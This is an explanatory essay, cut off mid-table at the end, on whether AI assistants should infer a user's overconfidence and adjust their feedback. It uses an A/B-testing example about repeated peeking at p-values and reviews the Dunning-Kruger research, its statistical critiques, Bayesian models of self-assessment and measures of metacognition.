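# Should AI assistants infer that a user is overconfident and adjust their feedback?

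## What the assistant would have to do

People ask AI assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude to edit their reports, check their calculations and comment on their plans. An assistant could also use a person's messages to estimate how much they know and how sure they are, and give blunter, gentler or fuller feedback when their confidence doesn't seem to match their knowledge. This estimate is a *user model*, and *tailored feedback* is feedback whose content, depth, order or tone depends on the user model as well as on the work. Whether an assistant should use a user model to look for overconfidence depends partly on psychology, on what a few lines of text can reveal, and on how the adjusted feedback affects people.

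### An A/B test and a p-value

Suppose a user writes that they ran an A/B test, checked it every day for two weeks and reached p = 0.04. They are certain the new page wins and only want the summary polished.

An A/B test randomly shows each visitor one of two versions of a web page and compares how many in each group buy something or sign up. The p-value measures only how often chance would produce a difference at least this big if the two pages were equally good. A p-value of 0.04 means four times in a hundred. By convention, anything under 0.05 counts as "significant", so the user seems to have a result.

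The daily checking is a problem because an ordinary p-value assumes that the experimenter chose the sample size beforehand, and each extra look is another chance to mistake a fluke for a real difference. Miller (2010), in *How Not To Run an A/B Test*, imagines looking at the data twice, after 200 observations and after 500. A chance difference can be significant at 200 and fade by 500. An experimenter who waits until the end never acts on it, but one who stops at the first significant result declares a winner at 200 and never collects the data that would have corrected the mistake.

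Checking daily for two weeks greatly increases the chance of a false positive. *Size of cancer clinical trials and stopping rules* (Pocock, 1978) gives the error rates for medical trials, where researchers face the same temptation. If two treatments work equally well and the threshold is 5%, an experimenter who tests once declares a false winner 5% of the time. The figure rises to 14% with five tests, 19% with ten and 25% with twenty. Fourteen daily looks fall between the last two figures, so about one in five pages that make no difference would be declared a winner at some point. Pocock's remedy is a stricter threshold at every look, 0.0106 for ten looks and 0.0086 for fifteen. The user's 0.04 is well above both. The error rate may be higher still for web data, because the same visitors come back on consecutive days. *Let Them Peek* (Perini, Garrard and colleagues, 2026), a paper from Meta,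 warns that treating those return visits as fresh evidence raises the false-positive rate.

Looking does no harm in itself, though. Miller allows it as long as the experimenter still runs the test to its planned end. Perini and colleagues designed a test that permits daily looks from day five, with stopping boundaries that allow for them, and it cut the average test from 14 days to about eight. So the user's 0.04 is valid if they committed to two weeks on day one and took the figure from day fourteen, but not if they stopped because the number had finally dropped below 0.05. The message doesn't make clear which they did, although the word "reached" may suggest the second.

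Even a p-value of 0.04 from a properly run test falls well short of certainty. It is the probability of seeing a difference at least this large if the pages were equal, not a 96% probability that the new page is better.

### Five steps from message to feedback

An assistant that wanted to respond to the user as well as to the statistics would have to do something like this:

| Step | What goes in | What comes out | In the example |
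|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Read the text | The message, plus any earlier ones the assistant has kept | Claims, wording, the request | Daily checks, p = 0.04, "certain", polish only |
| 2. Estimate competence | Signs of skill and error in the text | A guess at how well the person does this kind of task | Can run a test; may not know about repeated looks |
| 3. Estimate confidence | The person's words about how sure they are | A probability, or a rough level, for one claim or for the whole work | Close to 100% that the new page wins |
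| 4. Compare the two | Both estimates, on the same scale | A gap in one direction or the other, or none | Probably too sure |
| 5. Change the feedback | The gap, and an assessment of the work | A reply with different content, depth, order or tone | Perhaps the warning first and the polishing second |

*Competence* is how well a person performs a defined kind of task, as shown by an independent measure. The kind of task matters because our user may design excellent pages and set up clean experiments but still not know enough about stopping rules. They may also know all about stopping rules and have left the detail out of a message about prose style. Nobody has tested them, so the assistant has to estimate their competence from a paragraph.

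*Confidence* is how likely a person thinks it is that an answer, or their work as a whole, is right. It comes from *metacognition*, a person's monitoring of their own knowledge and performance. Psychologists can measure metacognition only by collecting many answers from the same person. *Calibration* is how well confidence matches accuracy. If a person is well calibrated, 80% of the claims they hold with 80% confidence are true. *Miscalibration* is confidence that is too high or too low for the person's accuracy.

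The assistant would then subtract the user's expected accuracy from their confidence. If the user is 99% sure, and people of their skill are right about 70% of the time when they make claims like this one, the gap is 29 percentage points. I made up both numbers for this example, and the assistant would more or less have to make up its own. The Dunning-Kruger pattern, the finding that the lowest scorers overestimate themselves most, can't replace the confidence estimate, because a pattern across a group of test-takers doesn't show how sure this user is.

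Most of the process has a precedent in teaching software. *Adaptive Educational Systems*, by Shute and Zapata-Rivera, describes a cycle in which the software captures information about the learner, analyzes it into a model, selects content and presents it. In one variant, the learner can overwrite parts of the model, which Shute and Zapata-Rivera expect to make the diagnosis less uncertain. To infer overconfidence, an assistant would also have to estimate the user's confidence and compare it with their estimated ability. It would have less evidence to work from. Teaching software can record how a learner does on problems with known answers, and each further success on a hard problem strengthens the inference about their ability. An assistant with one message about one A/B test has no such record.

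An assistant that accurately estimates a user's overconfidence would still have to use that estimate to change its feedback. *The Path to Conversational AI Tutors* (2026) describes how a tutor could do this when a student answers wrongly. If the student has probably not mastered the topic, the tutor gives a worked example and then close guidance through a parallel problem. If mastery looks moderate, it gives targeted hints. Adak, Hazra and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLM Tutors Actually Teach?*, coded 88 studies of tutors built on large language models, the kind of system behind today's assistants. Twenty of the studies explicitly modelled the learner's state, and 14 of those used the model to choose a later action. Only nine combined a learner model, an action that depended on it, an explicit teaching policy and a measured outcome.

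More worryingly, an assistant could read the A/B tester correctly and still send the reply it would have sent anyway. *MisconceptDialogue* (2026), an experiment on maths tutoring, gave tutors a correct diagnosis of the learner's misconception and found no detectable benefit over tutoring without one (p = 0.263). It also tested wrong diagnoses and found little evidence that the tutors reliably relied on the diagnoses they were given. The experiment tested only one way of presenting the diagnosis, and another might work better.

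### Three kinds of overconfidence

Overconfidence is confidence above what is warranted, and psychologists have used the word for three different errors. Moore and Healy (2008), in *The Trouble With Overconfidence*, separate them:

- *Overestimation* is thinking one scored higher than one did. A student believes he got five questions right on a ten-question quiz and got three.
- *Overplacement* is thinking one ranks higher than one does. A student guesses that her score was the best in the class when half the class beat her.
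- *Overprecision* is being too certain that a belief is correct. Asked how long the Nile is, people give a range that they are 90% sure contains the answer, and ranges like these contain it less than half the time.

"Certain the new page wins" expresses great certainty about a single belief, which suggests overprecision. Moore and Healy point out that overprecision and overestimation can't be told apart for a single claim with two possible answers, since being too sure of the answer also means overrating one's performance on it. The user has written nothing about how they compare with other analysts, so there is no evidence of overplacement. An assistant that labels them "overconfident" and then adopts the tone one might take with a person who looks down on colleagues has mistaken one kind of overconfidence for another.

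The same person can also show one of the three without another in a single session. Moore and Healy gave 82 students 18 short trivia quizzes each, some easy and some hard, and paid them for accurate guesses about their scores. On the hard quizzes, the students scored 0.71 out of 10 on average and believed they had scored 1.50. On the easy ones, they scored 8.86 and believed they had scored 8.64. Their errors in placement went the other way, since they tended to think they had done worse than others on hard quizzes and better than others on easy ones.

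Moore and Healy explain this without appealing to vanity. In their account, people expect a certain score before a quiz, get an imperfect sense of how they did, and guess a score somewhere between the two. Someone who expected five out of ten and got one will guess too high. They know even less about everyone else's scores, so their guess about others stays closer to five, and they conclude that they did worse than average. If this account is right, the same student would look overconfident or underconfident to an assistant depending on how hard the task was and whether the assistant asked about their score or how they compared with others.

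### Three proposals

"Adjust the feedback to the user" can mean several things, and they call for very different amounts of guesswork.

Adjusting feedback can mean fitting the explanation to the person's level. The verdict on the A/B test stays the same and only the wording changes. For a newcomer, the assistant briefly explains why each extra look at the results is another chance for a fluke. It can tell a statistician in one line that there were fourteen unadjusted looks, so the threshold should be near 0.009 unless the end date was fixed in advance. To do this, the assistant needs to estimate how competent the user is, but not how confident they are.

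In *ExPerT*, Park, Tark and Gong (2026) infer a level from novice to expert for each question, using its text and the person's typing rhythm, and then adjust the detail and terminology of the answer. They collected 1,270 questions from 40 students, and average satisfaction rose from 3.71 to 4.36 out of 5 when the answers matched the students' self-reported level. Self-reported level may well be good enough for choosing vocabulary, but it is useless for detecting overconfidence because it is itself a statement of confidence. A system that learned "competence" from such labels would be comparing one measure of the person's confidence with another.

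An assistant could instead check whether the evidence for a particular claim justifies how certain it sounds. In the example, it would polish the summary, change "the new page wins" to something like "the new page was ahead when we ended the test, which we had been checking daily", and explain why. To do this, the assistant has to judge how strongly the sentence is worded and how much the test supports, but not how skilled the user is. It would, and should, give the same correction to a professor of statistics who sent the same message.

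Treating the person as generally overconfident goes much further. The assistant might open with the flaw in stronger language, or withhold the polished summary until the user has rerun the test. It might question other statements that the user gave no reason to doubt. If it keeps a memory between conversations, it could record that the user "tends to be overconfident" and apply that judgment when they ask about a budget next week.

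Inferring that a user is overconfident makes sense only if overconfidence is a fairly stable feature of people, and researchers disagree about whether it is. *Is overconfidence an individual difference?* (Li, Hale and Moore, 2025) compared people's overconfidence across tasks, occasions and measures and found mixed evidence, with some stability across domains and over time. *Is Overconfidence a Trait?* is more favourable to the idea. Two rival research teams agreed on the critical tests beforehand and gave 942 American adults tasks on which performance was meant to be random, so that differences in skill would not affect the results. People who expected to do well on one such task tended to expect it on the others, and the teams concluded that overconfidence "might be a trait". They had several tasks built for the purpose, however, while the assistant has only one use of the word "certain"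 in one message.

All three proposals also apply to underconfident users, who are easy to overlook. Suppose a second user fixed the sample size before the test began, looked at the result once, and got p = 0.004. They write that they are "not really a numbers person", that they have probably misread the result, and that they would like the summary toned down. Fitting the explanation to their apparent level would give them a gentle introduction to p-values, which they may not need, since running the test properly is better evidence of their skill than the apology is. Responding to the claim would mean telling them that the test was sound and that their original wording was closer to the evidence than the toned-down version they asked for. Treating them as a generally underconfident person would mean encouraging them about everything, including whatever they get wrong next. An assistant that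 looked only for overconfidence would tone down the summary as asked, and a better page might never go live.

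## Do the least skilled overestimate themselves most?

An assistant that takes a user for a beginner might also assume that they are overconfident, because people who know little supposedly can't tell how little they know. That idea gets most of its authority from a study by two psychologists. *Unskilled and Unaware of It* (Kruger and Dunning, 1999) reported that students who outscored about 12% of the group thought they had outscored about 62%. Psychologists have argued ever since over whether the gap reflects something about unskilled people or would appear in almost any set of imperfect guesses.

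### The 1999 studies

Kruger and Dunning tested Cornell undergraduates on humour, logic and grammar. In each of four studies, the students took a test and then guessed their percentile. In three, they also guessed how many questions they had got right. Kruger and Dunning sorted the students by score into four roughly equal groups, called quartiles, and compared each group's average guess with its average result.

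In the humour test, students rated 30 jokes, and their score was how closely their ratings matched those of professional comedians. (Eight comedians answered Kruger and Dunning's emails, and the researchers dropped one whose ratings didn't agree with the rest.) The other three tests had right answers. Two used multiple-choice questions, one on logic and the other on grammar. The last used Wason selection tasks, puzzles in which people choose which cards to turn over to check a rule about what is on the cards' two sides.

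These are the averages for the bottom quartile:

| Test | Students tested | In bottom quartile | True percentile | Guessed percentile | Questions right | Guessed right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humour | 65 | 16 | 12 | 58 | – | – |
| Logic, 20 questions | 45 | 11 | 12 | 62 | 9.6 | 14.2 |
| Grammar, 20 questions | 84 | 17 | 10 | 61 | 9.2 | 12.9 |
| Wason, 10 puzzles | 140 | 37 | 13 | 53 | 0.3 | 5.5 |

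The famous 62nd percentile figure covers all four studies and matches the average of the bottom quartiles' ratings of their general ability (58, 68, 67 and 55). The table shows their guesses about the test itself, except for humour, where Kruger and Dunning asked only about ability. The bottom quartile showed both overplacement and overestimation. The top quartile underestimated their rank. On the logic test, they scored at the 86th percentile but guessed the 68th.

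Kruger and Dunning's explanation is that the skill needed to do a task is often the skill needed to judge it. Someone who doesn't know a grammar rule will break it and won't notice the mistake when rereading the sentence. People also tend to choose the answer that looks best to them, so someone who can't see their errors will assume the test went well. The best students, they argue, know roughly how they did but wrongly assume that everyone else found the test easy too.

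A follow-up to the grammar study supports this. Four to six weeks later, students from the top and bottom quartiles graded five other people's tests. The grades the top quartile gave correlated 0.66 with the true scores, compared with 0.37 for the bottom quartile. After seeing how others had answered, the top students raised their estimates of their own rank, but the bottom students didn't lower theirs, even though they had just looked at better work than their own.

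Kruger and Dunning expected this pattern only where knowing about a subject more or less amounts to being good at it, as with grammar. A poor golfer, by contrast, can see when a shot has gone badly wrong. To overestimate themselves, people must also know enough to think they can produce an answer. Few people overestimate their ability to translate Slovenian proverbs, for example.

The Wason study also tested whether training changes how well people judge their own answers. After the test, half the students had a short lesson in the logic of the puzzles while the rest did an unrelated task. Everyone then judged which of their own answers were right. Among bottom-quartile students, those who had taken the lesson judged 9.3 of their ten answers correctly, compared with 3.5 for those who hadn't. The trained students lowered their estimate of how many puzzles they had solved from 5.3 to 1.0, and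 their estimated percentile from the 51st to the 32nd. The untrained students raised their estimate of puzzles solved from 5.8 to 6.3 and kept their estimated percentile at the 55th.

This is the best evidence in the paper for the explanation, because a statistical quirk in the original scores wouldn't explain why guesses changed after a lesson. But it is fairly narrow. The bottom quartile had solved almost nothing, which suggests that most of them were consistently applying a wrong rule, and the lesson taught them the right one. People who don't know the rule can't check their own answers. That doesn't mean they judge themselves poorly in general, or that a gap on another test has the same cause.

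Dunning (2022) adds in *The Dunning-Kruger effect and its discontents* that the pattern is strongest when people hold a systematic misconception. For example, some people assume that money grows in a straight line, so they confidently answer that £100 will be worth £200 after 20 years at 5% compound interest. The right answer is £265. An A/B tester who has never heard that checking the data repeatedly matters would be in much the same position.

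### The same gaps without any difference in insight

Suppose nobody has any idea how they did and everyone guesses the 62nd percentile. The bottom quartile runs from 0 to 25, so its true average is 12.5 and its members guess 49.5 points too high on average (Fortune, 2023). The gaps for the other three quartiles are +24.5, −0.5 and −25.5 points.

People usually have some idea how they did, so let the guesses rise a little with true rank:

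guess = 62 + 0.3 × (true percentile − 50)

Someone in the exact middle still guesses 62, and every ten points of real rank add three points to the guess.

| Quartile | True average | Gap if everyone guesses 62 | Average guess under the formula | Gap under the formula |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bottom | 12.5 | +49.5 | 50.75 | about +38 |
| Second | 37.5 | +24.5 | 58.25 | about +21 |
| Third | 62.5 | −0.5 | 65.75 | about +3 |
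| Top | 87.5 | −25.5 | 73.25 | about −14 |

Both sets of gaps show the Dunning-Kruger pattern, yet nobody in either imaginary group is worse at self-assessment than anyone else, because they all follow the same rule. Kruger and Dunning found very similar gaps, with +50 at the bottom and −18 at the top on the logic test, and +40 and −11 on the Wason puzzles. The Cornell students may not have been guessing by a common rule, but quartile averages alone can't rule that out.

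Several different mechanisms produce or enlarge these gaps, and people who call the pattern an artefact don't always mean the same one.

The gap is the guess minus the score, so comparing gaps with scores puts the score on both sides and builds in a correlation. If guess = a + b × score, then gap = a − (1 − b) × score, so the gap falls as scores rise whenever b is below 1. The gap is the same at every score only if guesses rise point for point with scores.

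*The Dunning–Kruger effect does not account for Covid-scepticism or vaccine hesitancy* (McIntosh, Claydon and colleagues, 2026) concludes that researchers shouldn't measure self-insight by the gap between people's self-ratings and their test scores. It describes a study by Claessens and colleagues, in which 2,043 hospital visitors took a quiz about Covid-19 and rated their own knowledge out of ten. The bottom quartile got about 35% right and the top quartile about 55%, but people at every level rated themselves at roughly seven. By this measure, the least knowledgeable overestimated themselves most simply because their scores were lowest.

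Regression to the mean is one reason for b to fall below 1. When two measures correlate imperfectly, people who are extreme on one are on average less extreme on the other. *Illusions of Understanding in the Sciences* gives the example of students with extremely high midterm marks, who tend to get less extreme marks on the final because their midterm results were partly luck. The same thing happens with self-estimates. Some students land in the bottom quartile because they had a bad day, so a guess based on how they usually do will look inflated. A more reliable test reduces the effect of luck, but even with no luck involved, guesses would correlate imperfectly with scores because people know only roughly how they did.

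Regression alone would produce gaps of equal size at the top and bottom. If everyone guessed the 50th percentile, the bottom quartile would overestimate themselves by an average of 37.5 points and the top quartile would underestimate themselves by the same amount. Kruger and Dunning conceded in 1999 that regression "virtually guarantees" that the lowest scorers' guesses will be less extreme than their results, but in their defence they pointed out that the bottom quartile was nearly four times as far off as the top.

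Most people's tendency to rate themselves above average can account for that lopsidedness. *Why the unskilled are unaware* (Ehrlinger, Johnson and colleagues, 2008) cites a survey in which 94% of college professors thought they did above-average work. If everyone guessed 62 instead of 50, the gap would grow from +37.5 to +49.5 at the bottom and shrink from −37.5 to −25.5 at the top.

The limits of the scale also matter, because a student at the 3rd percentile can guess at most three points too low but up to 96 points too high. Even if errors are random, students near the bottom will therefore guess too high on average, and those near the top will guess too low.

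### The critics and the replies

In *Unskilled, unaware, or both?* (2002), Krueger and Mueller (Krueger isn't the Kruger of the 1999 paper) argued that regression and the better-than-average tendency together explain the pattern. In their replication, they tested several variables that might link low skill to inflated guesses and found no evidence that any did. The errors at the top and bottom were also no longer lopsided once they statistically removed either regression or the better-than-average tendency.

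Critics had blamed part of the regression on unreliable tests. Ehrlinger and colleagues, including Kruger and Dunning, set out to answer this criticism. They asked 124 psychology students to guess how they had done on a course exam. The students' ranks correlated only 0.52 with their ranks on a second exam five weeks later, so a single exam was a rather noisy measure. The standard correction divides the slope of the guesses by this correlation. The bottom quartile overplaced themselves by 49 points, and the correction reduced this by only about five. Similarly, the worst debaters at a college tournament overestimated the judges' scores by 2.0 points before correction and 1.9 after.

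Luck on the test therefore explains little of the gap, but weak self-knowledge shared by everyone could still explain a lot of it. The quartile averages on the course exam give a b of about 0.17, and dividing by 0.52 raises it to about 0.32. That is close to the slope in the formula above, which makes the bottom quartile's self-estimates 38 points too high even though everyone has the same insight.

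Ehrlinger and colleagues also tested whether poor scorers overestimated themselves just to save face. They offered students $100 for guessing exactly how many of 20 logic questions they had answered correctly. Nobody won it, and the offer didn't make the guesses more accurate. At a shooting competition, they offered gun owners money for matching their confidence to their accuracy on a gun-safety quiz. If anything, this made the worst scorers surer of their answers. Pride may still play some part, since Kim, Chiu and Bregant (2015), in *Unskilled and Don't Want to Be Aware of It*, found a smaller gap when they led people to see a test of visual puns as having little to do with themselves.

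Burson, Larrick and Klayman (2006) objected that the pattern depends on how hard the task seems. If everyone ranks themselves high on easy tasks and low on hard ones, as Moore and Healy's students tended to, top scorers will look accurate on easy tasks and bottom scorers on hard ones. Ehrlinger and colleagues responded by testing people on real-life tasks, and still found the usual pattern on a course exam. The average mark was 71%, so the exam may not have felt hard enough to test the objection. Their stronger point is that the bottom quartile also overestimated how many questions they got right, an estimate that doesn't require comparing themselves with anyone else.

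They then tried to work out whether the students had misjudged their own scores or their classmates'. From four datasets, they calculated that bottom-quartile students would have put themselves at the 28th percentile instead of the 58th if they had known their own scores. If they had known the average score instead, they would have put themselves at the 63rd, because they had overrated their classmates too. So their main error was overestimating their own scores. That fits Kruger and Dunning's account, but it would also happen if most people, whatever their skill, guessed a middling-to-high score.

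Krajč and Ortmann (2008) raised a different objection from Krueger and Mueller's. They proposed that poor performers misjudge themselves by no more than anyone else, but mostly overestimate because they have so little room to guess lower. Their argument also depended on ability following a particular skewed distribution, and they offered no data. In *How unaware are the unskilled?*, Schlösser, Dunning and colleagues (2013) tested the proposal in three studies. They found that it failed to predict how poor performers misjudged themselves, but was much better at predicting how top performers did.

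Their reply predates *A Statistical Explanation of the Dunning–Kruger Effect* (Magnus and Peresetsky, 2022), which presents a model in which the limits of the scale alone produce the pattern. Halfway through a statistics exam, 665 economics students in Moscow predicted their mark out of 100, with a bonus point for coming within three marks. The model treats each prediction as the student's true mark plus a random error, adjusted to stay between 0 and 100. This adjustment leads weak students to overestimate their marks and strong students to underestimate theirs. Magnus and Peresetsky report that the model fits the data almost perfectly and conclude that the pattern is a statistical artefact.

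The fit is less convincing than it sounds, because the closely matching curve assumes errors with a standard deviation of about 30 points, while the students' actual prediction errors had a standard deviation of 13. When Magnus and Peresetsky estimated the error size by a method that accounts for the spread of the predictions, they got 12.7. The curve based on that estimate matches the weaker students but fits the stronger ones less well, which they attribute to having few students with marks above 60. The limits of the scale surely contribute something, but with errors of around 13 points they should matter mainly for students near either end.

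Gignac and Zajenkowski (2020) looked for evidence that the artefacts wouldn't produce so easily. If poor performers have less insight, their guesses should be more scattered than good performers' guesses, and the line relating guesses to ability should curve. They compared measured and self-rated intelligence in a sample of the general public. The guesses were equally scattered across ability levels, and they found much less support for the Dunning-Kruger account than the quartile method gives.

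Hiller argues in a published comment that the even scatter probably comes from how Gignac and Zajenkowski converted people's ratings of their own intelligence into IQ points. People marked one of 25 columns running from very low to very high, according to *The Dunning-Kruger of disproving Dunning-Kruger*, a critical post on the forum LessWrong. Gignac and Zajenkowski converted these columns into IQ points in equal steps, although IQ scores follow a bell curve. In a later paper, *Rethinking the Dunning-Kruger effect*, Gignac (2024) looked for bends in the line and concluded, in the words of the subtitle, that the effect has a "negligible influence on a limited segment of the population".

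In a separate exchange in 2022, McIntosh and Della Sala's *The persistent irony of the Dunning-Kruger Effect*, published in The Psychologist, criticises "double dipping", which means using the same test score both to rank people and to measure how far off their guesses are. Bad luck on the test then puts a student in the bottom quartile and also widens the gap between their guess and their score. Dunning replies that Feld and colleagues (2017) avoided this by sorting economics students by their grades in earlier courses and then comparing their guesses with their results on a new exam. The pattern was somewhat smaller but still there. Like the correction for reliability, this method removes the effect of luck on the test, but if everyone guessed about the same mark, students with poor grades would still guess too high on average.

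Dunning also cites evidence that doesn't involve subtraction. In a class of 95 medical students learning cardiopulmonary resuscitation, 36 failed a test of it. Only three of the 36 realised they had failed, and the number rose to 17 after they watched a video of themselves. But to show that the students who failed had less insight than those who passed, one would also need to know how many of those who passed thought they had failed.

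### A rational person with a prior

Moore and Healy's idea that people guess a score somewhere between what they expected and how the test seemed to go can be stated more exactly as Bayesian inference. This is the rule for combining a prior belief with new evidence, giving more weight to more reliable evidence. Here the evidence is a person's feeling about whether each answer was right. In *A rational model of the Dunning–Kruger effect supports insensitivity to evidence* (2021), Jansen, Rafferty and Griffiths modeled a person who makes this inference correctly, and used the model to test Kruger and Dunning's explanation against a simpler one.

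In the basic version, a person's chance of getting a question right is

p = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − β))

where θ is their ability and β is the difficulty of the question. If the two are equal, p is one half. The person doesn't know θ and starts with a prior, a bell curve of plausible values around some mean.

The other important quantity is an error parameter, ε: the chance of being wrong about whether an answer was right. The probability that the person believes they got a question right is then

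(1 − ε) × p + ε × (1 − p)

The full model also allows for lucky guesses on multiple-choice questions.

Everyone starts from the same prior, so a more optimistic one raises everyone's estimate. In the simulations, an optimistic prior made overestimation much worse, while a pessimistic one made everyone except the lowest scorers underestimate themselves.

The error parameter, ε, flattens the line because it makes the evidence less informative. Suppose a strong student gets 90% of questions right and a weak one gets 30%. With ε at zero, they feel right 90% and 30% of the time, so each can easily tell which they are. With ε at 0.4, they feel right 58% and 46% of the time. A student who feels right about half the time could then be either, so the rational estimate stays close to the prior. At 0.5, feeling right carries no information about being right, so everyone gives the same estimate whatever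 they scored.

A moderately optimistic prior and a chance of misjudging one's own answers (ε) that is the same for everyone are enough to produce the Dunning-Kruger pattern. This is a psychological form of regression, in which people reasonably pull their estimates towards what they expected. Low scorers could therefore overestimate themselves even if they are no worse than others at spotting their mistakes.

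Kruger and Dunning's explanation requires ε to be higher for people with lower scores, so Jansen and colleagues added a second version of the model in which ε falls steadily as the score rises. This bends the line, making it flatter at the low end. The two versions differ mostly at very high and very low scores, where small studies have few people, and grouping people into quartiles hides the difference entirely.

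Jansen and colleagues repeated the grammar and logic studies with about 4,000 people each, recruited online, using questions as close as possible to the originals. After exclusions, they analysed results from 3,515 people for grammar and 3,543 for logic. On grammar, the average score was 10.2 out of 20 and the average estimate was 12.5. On logic, the averages were 9.5 and 10.9.

The version with a varying ε did better for both grammar and logic. Jansen and colleagues compared the versions with the Bayesian information criterion, a score that penalises extra parameters and is better when lower. Letting ε vary lowered the score from 19,303 to 19,274 for grammar and from 19,847 to 19,798 for logic, which is strong evidence by the usual standards. In the best fit for grammar, the chance of misjudging an answer fell from 45% for someone who scored zero to 35% for someone with full marks. For logic,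 it fell from 50% to 35%.

This is better support for Kruger and Dunning than anything in the original paper, since a shared prior and equal insight can't fully explain the bend. But the bend is slight, and the version of the model in which everyone has equal insight did nearly as well. Letting ε vary reduced the squared error by only about 1% for grammar and 1.6% for logic. If the model is right, even people with full marks were poor judges of their own answers. The result fits Gignac's "negligible influence" better than the tone of the dispute suggests. Low scorers do seem worse at telling whether they are right, but most of their overestimation comes from things they share with everybody else.

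### Evidence from 2025 and 2026

Recent studies mostly find the same gap but disagree about whether to call it the Dunning-Kruger effect. *Overconfidence in ability to discern cancer misinformation*, published in 2025, reports that people in the lowest quartile put themselves at the 60th percentile on average, about the same as people in the second and third. The average for the whole sample was the 62nd, so the results are very close to what they would be if everyone had guessed 62. But the median participant underestimated their score by one question. An assistant would therefore have found the group mildly overconfident if it asked about rank, but slightly underconfident if it asked about scores.

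*Study finds little evidence of the Dunning-Kruger effect in political knowledge* (Dolan, 2025) describes research in which people who knew little about politics generally admitted it. McIntosh and colleagues asked 537 British adults how sure they were of each answer on a science and probability quiz, and those who knew less were less confident. There is also some support for the Dunning-Kruger effect. A 2025 twin study by Nedelec, Dunkel and van der Linden looked at how people judge their own intelligence. A passage apparently from that study, quoted in the forum thread *Do deniers of the Dunning-Kruger Effect thereby exhibit the DK Effect?*, claims potential support for the effect but calls it "weak and relatively isolated".

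### What survives on every account

Dunning rightly points out that the misjudgements are still there, whatever produces them. He gives the example of more than 1,100 medical students on an obstetrics and gynaecology rotation. Those who got a D+ or lower on the final exam had expected a B− on average, and those who got an A had expected a B+. Even if regression to the mean explains the weaker students' optimism, their supervisors still have to deal with it.

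Neither side disputes that, on many ordinary tests, the lowest scorers overestimate their overall result on average. We can't tell from that average whether a particular person guessed wrong, or why. Researchers also calculate it after sorting people by score. The A/B tester has no score, so an assistant would have to guess that they would score near the bottom, and then assume that they were typical of people who do. Some low scorers aren't typical, such as the three medical students who knew they had failed the resuscitation test.

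## How metacognition is measured, and how well

A single rating of one's whole performance can't measure insight, even when the rating is accurate. If everyone in a class guesses that they are at the 62nd percentile, the student who really is there will look self-aware, even though she has no more insight than her classmates. Another student may know exactly which questions he got wrong but guess his percentile badly because he misjudges how everyone else did.

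People can also seem more or less self-aware depending on what a researcher asks them. The hospital visitors who rated their knowledge of Covid-19 at roughly seven out of ten, regardless of how much they knew, also said how certain they were of each quiz answer. McIntosh and colleagues point out that the lowest scorers were considerably less certain than the highest. This suggests that the lowest scorers had some idea how little they knew, although their overall ratings suggest that they had none.

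### Confidence, one answer at a time

Psychologists measure insight by asking for a confidence rating after every answer, then checking whether people are surer of their right answers than of their wrong ones. *Metacognitive sensitivity* is how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones.

Imagine that three people each answer 100 questions with two options, and say each time whether they feel sure or unsure:

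| | Sure and right | Sure and wrong | Unsure and right | Unsure and wrong | Accuracy when sure | Accuracy when unsure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anna | 51 | 9 | 24 | 16 | 85% | 60% |
| Ben | 45 | 15 | 30 | 10 | 75% | 75% |
| Carla | 35 | 18 | 25 | 22 | 66% | 53% |

Anna and Ben both got 75 of 100 questions right, and both felt sure of 60 answers. If "sure" means 90% confident and "unsure" means 60%, they both average 78% confidence, three points above their accuracy, so they look identical on overall calibration. But if each went back over the 40 answers they were unsure about, Anna would find 16 of her 25 mistakes and Ben only 10 of his, which is no better than checking 40 answers at random.

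Carla is harder to judge. She got 60 right, and her confidence separates her right answers from her wrong ones less well than Anna's does. She may have less insight, or she may have had to guess more often, which would also lower her sensitivity because people can't know which of their guesses are right. To tell which, we need to know how much sensitivity someone with Carla's score could have had.

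Signal detection theory offers a way to work that out. Suppose the questions ask which of two circles contains more dots. The theory assumes that each glance gives a person some noisy evidence, which follows one bell curve when the left circle has more dots and another when the right one does. The curves overlap, so people make mistakes. The distance between their centres, in standard deviations, is d', a measure of how well the person can do the task:

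d' = z(H) − z(F)

Here H is how often the person answers "left" when that is correct, F is how often they answer "left" when it isn't, and z converts a proportion into a position on a bell curve. If Anna is equally accurate on both sides, H is 0.75 and F is 0.25, so her d' is 0.67 − (−0.67), or about 1.35. Carla's is about 0.5. Someone who guesses throughout has a d' of zero, even if they always guess "left".

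Maniscalco and Lau extended this to confidence. They imagined an ideal observer who has full access to the evidence behind each answer and feels sure whenever that evidence is strong enough. *Meta-d'* is the d' that this observer would need to produce the person's actual confidence ratings. Anna's meta-d' is about 1.35, Carla's about 0.5 and Ben's zero.

Dividing meta-d' by d' gives *metacognitive efficiency*, which is sensitivity relative to how well the person did the task. Anna and Carla both score about 1, so Carla uses the evidence she has as well as Anna uses hers. Ben scores zero. The ratio can exceed 1, for example when people notice a slip just after answering.

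*Metacognitive bias* is a general tendency to report high or low confidence. Researchers measure it by averaging a person's confidence separately for right and wrong answers, then taking the midpoint of the two averages. This keeps people from scoring higher just because they got more answers right. With the percentages above, Anna's bias score is 75.6 and Ben's is 78. Despite the name, a high score isn't necessarily a fault, because the calculation doesn't compare confidence with accuracy.

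Simpler measures of sensitivity are also affected by performance, bias or both. According to *The future of metacognition research* (2024), a plain correlation between confidence and accuracy changes with both. AUROC2 avoids the problem with bias. It is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer got a higher confidence rating than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. Anna scores 0.66, Carla 0.57 and Ben 0.50. Anna and Carla differ only in how much they could see, so AUROC2 still depends on performance.

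### Testing Kruger and Dunning's explanation

McIntosh, Moore and colleagues (2022), in *Skill and self-knowledge*, used these measures to test the claim that unskilled people overestimate themselves because they lack insight. They analysed results from 151 students and alumni, mostly from Edinburgh University. Each puzzle showed a three-by-three grid of shapes with one missing, and participants chose which of two shapes filled the gap. The grid disappeared after 17 seconds.

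The first 48 puzzles measured skill. The next 90 formed the test, and after each one people rated their confidence from 1 ("very uncertain") to 4 ("very certain"). At the end, they estimated their rank among 100 Edinburgh students and their score on a scale where zero meant pure guessing. Measuring skill on separate puzzles avoided double dipping, which means using the same score both to rank people and to measure their error.

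The Dunning-Kruger pattern still appeared. Skill correlated −0.57 with how far people overestimated their rank and −0.43 with how far they overestimated their score. On average, though, people underestimated their score, guessing 62 when it was 78. McIntosh and colleagues suggest that people hadn't allowed for how much they improved after the first 48 puzzles.

The confidence ratings gave these correlations with performance on the test, measured by d':

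| Measure | Correlation with performance | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Metacognitive sensitivity (meta-d') | 0.66 | 0.50 to 0.80 |
| Metacognitive efficiency (meta-d'/d') | −0.13 | −0.29 to 0.05 |
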